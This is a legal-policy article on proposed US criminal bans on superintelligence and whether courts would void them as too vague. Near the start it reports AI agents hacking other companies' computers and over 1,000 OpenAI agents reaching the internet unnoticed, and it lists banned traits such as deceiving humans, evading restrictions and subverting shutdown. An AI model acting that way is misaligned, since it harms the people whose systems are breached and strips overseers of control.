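# Criminal bans on building superintelligence: vagueness, advance notice and fair warning to developers

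## Proposals to make building superintelligence a crime

Artificial superintelligence is AI that exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. The term usually refers to a system that does not exist yet, and researchers have no agreed test for recognizing one. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in the US Congress that would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for building such a system. The bill raises the question of whether a court could lawfully imprison someone for building something that nobody can yet define exactly.

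Many supporters of a ban worry most about recursive self-improvement, a route to superintelligence in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. They fear that people would no longer be able to follow the process, and then no longer be able to stop it.

In criminal law, an element is a fact that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Under a ban on superintelligence, one element a jury would have to find is that the defendant's system was a superintelligence. Mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind") is the state of mind an offense requires: purpose, when the defendant wants the result; knowledge, when the defendant is practically certain of it; or recklessness, when the defendant sees a serious risk and takes it anyway. A felony is a crime punishable by more than a year in prison.

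Two legal limits apply to any law that makes building superintelligence a crime. The vagueness doctrine, part of American due process, voids a criminal law that fails to give fair notice of what it forbids or that invites arbitrary enforcement. The legality principle bars punishing anyone for an act that the law had not defined as a crime when they did it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

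Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked into other companies' computers. In the OpenAI case, in July, more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's office also quoted earlier promises by all three companies to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way of holding them to those promises.

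The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gave the date as 3 September, but Sanders's office was still calling the legislation "forthcoming" that day. The difference matters because the sponsors' description of the central definition changed between the two dates.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's September 3 announcement, sets the threshold for superintelligence at parity with people. Their September 23 press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher threshold. Under both versions, a system can also qualify based on its power to do harm.

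| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that could be altered | covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the capabilities | no such words |
| Power to do harm | able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | able to "destroy or disempower humanity" |
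| Example of that harm | "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | "overthrowing the federal government" |

The later wording is the better guide to the bill as introduced. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) linked to the bill text and described a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, also described a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, in a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The later press release doesn't mention systems that someone could "easily" modify, but press releases leave out details, so this is weak evidence that the sponsors dropped the phrase from the bill.

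The change makes a large difference to developers. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that equals human reasoning. Under the September 3 wording, a prosecutor could have presented that remark to a jury as evidence that the model matched people across a broad range of tasks. Under the later wording, the prosecutor would have to show that the model was better than people in more than half of a list of domains that nobody has drawn up. The alternative test, the power to destroy or disempower humanity, requires no comparison with people, so a system could meet it while remaining worse than people at most things.

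### Precursor traits

The bill's ban on superintelligence may matter less in practice than a second ban it contains. In November 2026, the libertarian magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, reported that the introduced text also bans any system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six.

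The first forbidden ability on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: giving "uplift" (meaningful help) to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sanders's office included among the forbidden abilities on 3 September. These are precursor capabilities, which the law would forbid because of what they may lead to, whether or not the system has harmed anyone.

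Press accounts differ on how strict this part of the bill is. Stan described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, while Roll Call and Reason described a flat prohibition. If they are right, the bill may already cover products on the market. Reason based its main objection on the sponsors' September 23 release, in which Sanders and Casar wrote that today's models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Each phrase closely matches a trait listed in the bill.

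That argument is strong politically but somewhat weaker in court. A judge would start with the statute's text, and a defendant could argue that to "automate" research means to take over the whole process, not just speed up parts of it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, likewise read the bill as leaving some existing chatbots alone. Both statements could be true even if the bill banned the leading companies' best models.

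### Acts, persons and penalties

The sponsors' summaries mention two forbidden acts, developing and deploying, but reports of the full text list more. For superintelligence, Tom's Guide adds acquiring and distributing. For systems with precursor traits, Reason lists developing, possessing, funding and deploying, whether the deployment is internal or external. These additions considerably expand who could be prosecuted. The ban on funding covers investors, who may never see the model. The ban on possession covers anyone who holds a copy, including a researcher who downloaded it before its abilities were known. The ban on internal deployment covers a company that releases nothing and only uses a model to work on its own code.

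Reason and Tom's Guide both report that the required state of mind is recklessness, so prosecutors would not need to show that a developer wanted to build a forbidden system or knew that one would result. According to Tom's Guide, "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" would face prison for reckless violations. That phrase suggests that an ordinary engineer at a company would be safer than the executive who approved the training run or a hobbyist working alone. The sponsors' release describes broader penalties, for "any person or entity" that attempts to violate or circumvent the prohibitions, so a failed attempt could be punishable too.

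Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide reports that the government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation.

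### The pause and the new department

Alongside the two permanent bans, the bill would temporarily stop work on large new models. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, a measure known as training compute. It would begin immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

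Besides licensing, the department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a developer to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. An advisory board of scientists would assist the department. It would also work with the State Department to pursue international agreements, since the sponsors want the ban to hold everywhere.

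These provisions matter to the criminal ban because they create a department that could tell developers in advance whether a planned system would be legal. However, the ban on superintelligence applies without any action by the department. The sponsors say the ban is permanent and written into the statute, while the department's rules govern the systems that remain lawful.

### Status, and a clash of names

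The bill is not law. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate version, S. 5493, and its House companion, H.R. 10538, were both in committee by November 2026. The Associated Press had judged the proposal unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called publicly for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban.

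The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it under the new majority and could reword it then. Landes still expects trouble from Senate procedure, Democrats uneasy about 20-year sentences and the need for a definition that survives constitutional scrutiny. President Trump is another obstacle. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations General Assembly in September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

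Trump also complicated the vocabulary on 29 September 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the new term takes in the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition covers even a spam filter. The order leaves existing statutes alone but instructs the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of the new term. If Congress adopted a definition that broad and later banned "artificial superintelligence", federal law would have nearly identical names for ordinary software and for systems that are a felony to build. A full definition in the criminal statute would fix this,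 but a short ban that relied on the word's everyday meaning would be open to a vagueness challenge.

### Fines, a state felony and a treaty

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced an earlier, milder bill in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to test advanced AI systems. Developers who stayed outside the program would face civil fines of at least $1,000,000 a day, but no prison term. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar figure, and the Secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

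S. 2938 also defines superintelligence. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarizes the definition as covering systems that can work on their own for long periods, that "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities in most domains, and that may be able to modify themselves to escape human control. This sets the same low threshold as Sanders and Casar's first version ("match or exceed") and the same breadth as their second ("most domains"), but adds requirements for autonomy and self-modification that neither version has. The wording matters much less in S. 2938, though, because superintelligence is something the program monitors for, and a developer breaks the law by refusing to take part, which is easy to know and to prove. The bill had not reached floor debate by June 2026.

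Tennessee legislators, by contrast, proposed a heavy penalty for a technology that already exists. As first filed for the 2026 session, SB 1493 and its House companion HB 1455 would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or act as a companion, among other things. A Class A felony in Tennessee carries a sentence of 15 to 60 years. Although the bill does not concern superintelligence, it is a useful comparison for drafters because it places the crime at training and requires knowledge, a more demanding mens rea than recklessness. A developer can also find out whether a chatbot offers emotional support by talking to it, whereas no test that simple exists for whether an AI could disempower humanity.

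Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. They avoided the problem of recognizing superintelligence by setting the limit far below it. The draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of smaller ones and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Because a treaty like this binds governments, each country would have to pass its own criminal law to punish individual developers. In the United States, that law would be subject to the same vagueness doctrine as any other criminal statute.

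### Casar's narrower bill

In November 2026 Casar began to argue for a smaller bill against recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X early in the month. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that this "skinny bill" would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger Act.

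The larger Act gives him little to build on. Casar had told reporters in September that it targets recursive self-improvement, but Reason found the term only once in the text, undefined. The nearest thing to a rule is the first precursor trait, a model's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Recursive self-improvement, however, is a process that requires people to give the model computers, data and permission to work on its successor. A skinny bill could ban either the ability or the process. A company that owned a capable model but never used it for research would violate a ban on the ability but not a ban on the process.

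Another difficulty is that the process is already partly under way. The day before Casar's post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Reason acknowledges that people could argue over whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating research. If the law carried a prison sentence, a jury would have to decide that question.

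## How American courts decide that a criminal law is too vague

A developer charged with building a model that could "greatly accelerate" AI research would probably ask the judge to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that Congress wrote the law too vaguely to enforce. Under the vagueness doctrine, the developer could win by showing either that the law doesn't give fair notice or that it allows arbitrary enforcement. A law gives fair notice if an ordinary person, or an ordinary member of the relevant trade, could understand from its text what it forbids.

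### Notice and arbitrary enforcement

The usual starting point on notice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma had imposed severe, cumulative punishments on state contractors who paid their workers less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. Contractors could not work out that rate, because workers in one place earned a range of wages and the statute didn't define a locality's boundaries. The Court voided the law, reasoning that people of common intelligence should not have to guess what a criminal statute means.

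New Jersey once made it a crime for certain people with criminal records to belong to a "gang". In *Lanzetta v. New Jersey* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court looked for a settled meaning of the word in dictionaries and other writings, found several competing ones, and struck the law down. If a statute banned "superintelligence" without defining it, courts would likely search for a settled meaning in the same way.

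The leading case on arbitrary enforcement is *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). A California law required people who loitered or wandered the streets to give police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Most people could understand that requirement, but the Supreme Court struck down the law because it left officers to decide, without any standard, whether an answer was good enough. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices in this part of the opinion, tied this half of the doctrine to the separation of powers, under which Congress, not the police, prosecutors or courts, has to decide what is criminal.

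Some scholars doubt that this concern is special to vague laws. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that a clear statute can give prosecutors just as much power if it covers conduct so common that they must choose whom to charge. A ban with a very low compute limit, for example, would be clear but would still leave prosecutors to choose among many offenders, and the vagueness doctrine would not protect those developers.

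### How strict the judge will be

Courts require more clarity from some laws than from others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court collected the factors that make the test stricter or looser. A shop in Illinois had sued over a village's requirement of a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and it lost.

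| Factor | Effect on the test | A ban on building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Stricter for crimes than for civil penalties | Strict: up to 20 years in prison under the Sanders-Casar bill |
| Audience | Looser for businesses, which have reason to read the law before acting | Looser for companies, less so for a hobbyist who holds a copy of a model |
| State of mind | Looser if the offense requires a guilty state of mind | Recklessness helps the government somewhat |
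| A chance to ask | Looser if a business can get an answer beforehand | Depends on the powers of the proposed department |
| Constitutional rights | Stricter if the law threatens speech or association | Disputed for code and for training |

A ban on superintelligence would be a criminal statute, which favors a stricter test, but also a business regulation with a mens rea requirement, both of which favor a more lenient one. The Court has never said how much weight each factor carries, and Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes the factors as blunt categories. The village ordinance had the same mixture. It carried fines of only $10 to $500, but because the village conceded that it was "quasi-criminal", the Court thought a relatively strict test might be appropriate. A judge would have much more reason to be strict about a ban that carries a prison sentence.

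Courts might also apply a strict test to the sponsors' "corporate death penalty", even if Congress called it civil. Dimaya faced deportation, and the government argued for a more forgiving standard because deportation is a civil matter. Kagan and three colleagues rejected that argument because deportation is so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, doubted that courts should often apply a lower standard to civil laws. A company facing dissolution could use either argument.

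Drafters can make a law clearer by using terms its audience already understands. In the Illinois case, the Supreme Court agreed that the word "paraphernalia" alone would have given shopkeepers little warning. But the village attorney's guidelines named "roach clips", the small holders used to smoke the end of a marijuana cigarette. The Court found that term clear enough because the trade knew it and a shopkeeper could easily look it up. AI developers have a comparable understanding of training compute, which they count and report, but they don't share an understanding of superintelligence, so their expertise would help the government much less in defending a law built around that word.

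### Hard questions of proof and uncertain questions

The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) said in *United States v. Williams* that a law is vague if nobody can tell what fact the prosecution has to prove, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove. Much of the argument about a superintelligence ban depends on this distinction.

The case concerned a federal law against offering or seeking child pornography. The law covered speech that reflected a belief that the material was genuine, or that was intended to make someone else believe it was. A federal appeals court had struck the law down after imagining ambiguous emails, such as one headed "Good pics of kids in bed" with a photograph of sleeping toddlers attached, which either a proud grandparent or a child molester could have sent.

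The Supreme Court answered that close cases can arise under almost any statute, and that the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt deals with them. If the jury can't tell what the sender believed, it acquits. Whether someone held a belief is a true-or-false question, even when the answer is hard to find. By contrast, the Court had struck down laws that depended on whether conduct was "annoying" or "indecent", because those were subjective judgments that no definition, context or settled legal meaning had narrowed.

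A compute limit is easily precise enough. If a law forbade training with more than 10^26 operations, investigators might struggle to reconstruct what a company ran, especially if the company deleted its records, but everyone would know what they were trying to establish. If the law instead covered any model that "exceeds human performance in most domains", even complete evidence might not settle whether a model qualified. Two experts with full access to the model could agree on every test result and still disagree, because one counted chemistry as a single domain and the other counted it as ten.

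The power to "destroy or disempower humanity" is harder to classify. A prosecutor could make a serious argument, supported by *Williams*, that a system either has this power or lacks it, and that the lack of a known safe test is only a problem of proof. The defense would reply that the answer depends on the circumstances. A model might have the power with a million copies running and open access to the internet, but not on one isolated machine. Until the law specifies those conditions, the jury doesn't have a single factual question to answer. Once it does, most of the vagueness objection disappears, although the prosecution might still be unable to prove its case.

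### Why an imagined risk failed

Supporters of a ban want to punish people for creating a danger, so the U.S. Supreme Court's treatment of risk matters especially. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court held that a risk standard was too vague, though for an unusual reason. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, which normally carried up to 10 years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act required at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The Act defined that term to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes using explosives, and any felony that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of physical injury. One of Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

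Under the Court's earlier rulings, a judge had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether that case was risky enough, regardless of what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, used attempted burglary to illustrate the difficulty. One judge might picture an armed burglar in a violent struggle with a homeowner, while another might picture a burglar who runs away when someone shouts "Who's there?" from a window, and the statute gave no way to decide which was the ordinary case.

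The clause also didn't say how much risk was enough. The crimes it named gave little help, since even burglary varies in risk. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one at noon. The Court might have tolerated either uncertainty alone, but the two together meant judges had to guess. The Court had decided four cases on the clause since 2007 and kept changing its test. Lower courts disagreed about what kind of inquiry to make, which Scalia considered stronger evidence of vagueness than disagreement over particular crimes.

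The government warned that this reasoning would endanger dozens of laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk" or "unreasonable risk". Scalia replied that it would not, because almost all of those laws require a jury to judge how risky one defendant's conduct was on a particular occasion. A jury that hears how fast a driver was going, on which road and in what weather, can decide whether the risk was substantial without imagining a typical driver.

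Three years later, the Court applied the same reasoning in the case of James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines with two burglary convictions. Immigration judges had ordered his deportation under a definition covering any felony that "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of physical force. The government pointed out that this clause, unlike the one in *Johnson*, had no confusing list of example crimes and concerned only risks during the offense. The Court struck it down anyway, by five votes to four, because judges still had to imagine an ordinary case and apply an imprecise threshold to it. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), five justices struck down a clause that helped define a separate federal gun crime for the same reason.

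These cases leave room for a risk-based AI offense. Congress could make it a crime to conduct a training run that creates a substantial risk of a specified harm. A jury might find that risk difficult to judge, but it would be judging real conduct and could look at the run itself, the safeguards and the warnings that the developer received.

The precursor ban in the Sanders-Casar bill is more open to a vagueness challenge, if Reason's description is accurate, because it uses the words "could lead to". The jury would have a real model to examine, but to decide what it could lead to, jurors would have to imagine its successors, the people who might build them and a final product that has never existed. Scalia similarly asked about the shotgun how remote a danger could be and still count if it lay in some later crime.

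A court could avoid most of this difficulty by treating the six traits as a complete list and "could lead to" as an explanation of why Congress chose them. If the traits are only examples, the comparison with *Johnson* becomes much stronger. Scalia complained in that case that a general standard can become more confusing when a legislature ties it to poorly matched examples. The ability to help design a biological weapon and the ability to deceive people have so little in common that a developer would struggle to infer a seventh trait from them.

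### "Undue" restraints of trade

The best precedent for drafters who want a flexible standard is *Nash v. United States* (1913). The Sherman Act of 1890 made restraints of trade a crime, and in 1911 the Supreme Court read it to reach only unreasonable or "undue" restraints. The defendants in *Nash*, who came from the turpentine and rosin trade, argued that nobody could know in advance which restraints a jury would consider undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the argument, writing that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree. The Court later quoted this passage in *Johnson*.

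Under *Nash*, an executive can go to prison for misjudging whether a restraint of trade is "undue". That helps the government defend a law that punishes a developer for misjudging whether a system "greatly" accelerates research. A judge who took *Nash* seriously would not strike down the law just because it contained the word "greatly".

But the law Holmes was considering dealt with restraints of trade, which English and American judges had been ruling on for centuries before Congress made them a crime. A merchant's lawyer could therefore consult earlier decisions. When Congress later tried to punish grocers for charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate", there was no comparable body of decisions about fair prices, and the Court struck that law down in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921). The adjectives in the two laws are about equally loose, and the difference lay mostly in the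 earlier decisions behind the first law.

Holmes recognized a limit to *Nash* within a year. His opinion for the Court in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914) struck down a price law that required sellers to calculate what their goods would have been worth under market conditions that did not exist. The Court also quoted that case in *Johnson*, to contrast judging actual facts with judging "an imaginary condition". Courts have not had a century to interpret a standard for superintelligence, and some versions of one would require this same kind of hypothetical calculation.

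The maximum prison sentence also differs, at one year under the Sherman Act in 1913 and 20 years under the Sanders-Casar bill. Holmes didn't base his reasoning on the short sentence, and he noted that homicide law leaves matters of degree to juries even where the penalty is death. But under the factors the Court adopted later, a judge could reasonably expect a clearer definition for a new crime with a long sentence.

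### Who can bring the challenge

A developer can bring a facial challenge, claiming that a vague law is invalid as written, whoever is charged, or an as-applied challenge, claiming that it is invalid for one defendant's conduct. A successful facial challenge would free everyone from the law, while a successful as-applied challenge might free only the developer who brought it.

In the Illinois case, the Supreme Court said that a facial challenge to a law that doesn't affect speech succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications. It also said that someone whose conduct the law clearly covers can't complain that it is unclear for others. Flipside lost largely because of this rule. The shop sold roach clips and displayed a book called *Marijuana Grower's Guide* near its pipes, so it couldn't challenge the law for being unclear about paper clips sold next to a music magazine.

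*Johnson* weakened the first half of that rule. The government argued that the violent-felony clause should survive because it clearly applied to some crimes. The Court disagreed, noting that it had struck down laws against "unreasonable" prices and "annoying" conduct, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable and spitting in someone's face would plainly be annoying. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that a law is void only if it is vague in every application. Scalia called that requirement a tautology, because a court that finds a law vague can always declare it vague in every application.

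The Court didn't say how far this goes, and lower courts have disagreed. In *United States v. Bramer* (2016), the Eighth Circuit held that a defendant must still show that the law was vague as applied to his own conduct. The full Fourth Circuit, in *Manning v. Caldwell* (2019), read *Johnson* more broadly and allowed a facial challenge to a Virginia law about "habitual drunkards". The Congressional Research Service notes that a narrower ground for facial challenges existed before *Johnson*, because a statute that identifies no comprehensible course of conduct can't lawfully apply to anyone.

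The second half of the rule still applies when speech is involved. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach members of a Kurdish militant group how to use international law peacefully. Federal law made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to give designated terrorist groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance". The activists sued before being charged, and the Court heard the case because they faced a credible threat of prosecution. It rejected their vagueness claim, saying that the terms might be unclear in borderline cases but that teaching people a specific skill was plainly training.

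This precedent would be a problem for a frontier laboratory. The laboratory would have money for good lawyers and a strong reason to sue early, but its published test results and public statements about what its models can do could be used against it. If executives have told investors that a model automates most of their research, a judge may decide that the research-automation trait clearly covers it and refuse to consider harder cases. The laboratory's best argument would be that the definition doesn't clearly cover any model, even the most capable one in the world.

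A small developer could make a better as-applied argument. Suppose a three-person company adapts a freely available model to write software, and one customer finds that it speeds up some AI experiments by a fifth. The company can honestly say it doesn't know whether this "greatly" accelerates research. But to get a ruling before it is charged, it would have to show a credible threat of prosecution, and prosecutors might prefer to leave such a company alone. If it couldn't show that threat, it would have to stop the work or continue and raise the argument only if indicted. An as-applied victory would also leave the law in force for the large laboratories.

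### A first test in California

Courts have said little so far about vagueness in AI statutes. The clearest example is a challenge to California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect, claiming that it was too vague and would force the company to share valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

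In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, but a company must show that it is likely to succeed, a higher standard, to get an early injunction.

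In *xAI v. Bonta*, the judge decided only that xAI had not earned emergency relief against a state AI transparency law, and did not rule that the law was constitutional, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). The AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold such a law. The decision was appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

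AB 2013 carries no prison sentence, so the ruling gives little guidance on how clear a criminal ban would need to be. It does show that a company challenging an AI law early should describe its own systems and explain exactly which part of the text it can't apply to them. Under a criminal ban, putting that in a court filing would be dangerous, because prosecutors could read it.

### Code and training as speech

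The Supreme Court has said that whether a law threatens constitutional rights is perhaps the most important factor in deciding how clear the law must be. The Court also relaxes the rules on facial challenges in speech cases. As it explained in *Williams*, a challenger in such a case may argue that it is unclear whether a law covers a substantial amount of protected speech. Developers therefore have good reason to argue that building a model is a form of expression.

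The strongest cases for treating code as protected speech involve publishing source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A Ninth Circuit panel had reached a similar result in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a dispute over encryption software, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one.

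The Second Circuit has been more cautious. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), it agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied only an intermediate standard of justification because it found that the order was aimed at what the program did. A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the court had refused to protect trading software whose users followed its buy and sell signals mechanically.

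A trained model fits the second pair of cases better than the first. Its weights are billions of numbers that no programmer reads for their ideas, and people value them mostly for what they do. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model is speech. A developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. The government would answer that a training run is an industrial process rather than expression. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's words were speech, and training is further from expression than those words are.

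Different verbs in the same bill would probably face different tests. A ban on "developing" superintelligence looks mostly like a regulation of conduct. A ban on "distributing" it could reach a researcher who posts code and explains how it works, and that researcher could reasonably ask for the stricter test. The Supreme Court held in *Williams* that the First Amendment doesn't cover offers to engage in illegal transactions, so if building the system were a crime, asking investors for money to build it could be one too. An essay arguing that someone ought to build it would still be protected.

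## The principle that crimes must be defined in advance

The legality principle has four parts. A legislature may not make an act criminal after someone has done it. A court may not punish conduct that no written law forbids. Judges may not extend a crime by analogy, which means applying it to an act outside its wording because the act seems just as bad as those the wording covers. And the definition of a crime must be reasonably clear, a requirement whose American version is the vagueness doctrine.

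Legal systems enforce these parts to different degrees. The table compares American law with Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Article 103(2) of Germany's constitution (the Basic Law), and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

| | United States | European Convention | Germany | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retroactive crimes | Strict for legislatures, looser for courts | Applies to legislatures and courts | Strict | Strict |
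| No unwritten crimes | Strict in federal law; some states keep old judge-made crimes | Allows unwritten crimes that people can find out about and foresee | Strict; parliament must decide the essentials | Only crimes listed in the Statute |
| No vague crimes | Vagueness doctrine | Wording must be clear in most cases | Parliament must be precise, and courts must narrow broad wording | No separate rule; doubts favor the accused |
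| No extension by analogy | Lenity and fair warning | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden in express words |

### Retroactive laws in the United States

The U.S. Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass any "ex post facto" law, a law that punishes people for what they did before it existed. Justice Samuel Chase, in *Calder v. Bull* (1798), gave the definition that American courts still start from. The case concerned a will. Connecticut's legislature had ordered a new hearing after a probate court rejected the will, and the couple who lost an inheritance as a result called the order an ex post facto law. The Supreme Court disagreed. Chase explained that the ban covers only criminal laws, and he listed four kinds:

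- a law that makes an innocent act criminal after someone has done it
- a law that makes a crime more serious than it was at the time
- a law that increases the punishment for a past crime
- a law that lets prosecutors convict on less or different evidence than they needed at the time

Chase added that legislatures may "declare new crimes" for future cases. Congress could therefore ban building superintelligence even if it was legal before. It could not pass the ban in March and imprison someone for a training run that ended in February, but models that still exist after the law changes raise a harder problem.

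The rule against retroactive criminal laws also covers some changes to the evidence needed for a conviction. If prosecutors lost their first trials under a ban because experts couldn't agree on what the defendants had built, Congress might pass a law making a certain benchmark score sufficient proof that a system is a superintelligence. Prosecutors could use that law for later training runs. For an earlier run, the developer could cite *Carmell v. Texas* (2000), in which the Supreme Court overturned four convictions because Texas had dropped a requirement for corroborating evidence after the acts took place.

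### Judges who enlarge a crime

A court can produce the same unfairness by giving an old statute a new meaning. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black college students sat down in the restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore that served Black customers in every other department. After they took their seats, an employee put up a chain with a "no trespassing" sign. They stayed after the manager and the police told them to leave. The state convicted them under a law against entering land after notice not to enter. South Carolina's highest court upheld the convictions by reading "entry" to include staying after an order to leave.

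Justice William Brennan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, found no support for that reading in 95 years of South Carolina decisions. The state legislature apparently hadn't read the law that way either, because two months after the sit-in it passed a separate law against refusing to leave. Brennan concluded that due process forbids courts from applying a new reading to past conduct if the reading is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law. He considered this worse than an ordinary vague law, which at least puts people on notice that it might cover them, because a precise law gives them a false sense of security.

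The U.S. Supreme Court later held federal judges to the same standard in *Marks v. United States* (1977). The defendants had transported obscene material before the Court broadened the legal definition of obscenity, and the trial judge had let the jury apply the broader definition.

*Bouie* creates a problem for anyone drafting a narrow AI ban. If the ban covers "training" a model above a certain size, a developer might get around it by joining several smaller models. A court could decide that "training" includes joining models, but it might be able to apply that reading only to later conduct, so the first developer to rely on the text could go free. This defense gets stronger as the statute gets more precise.

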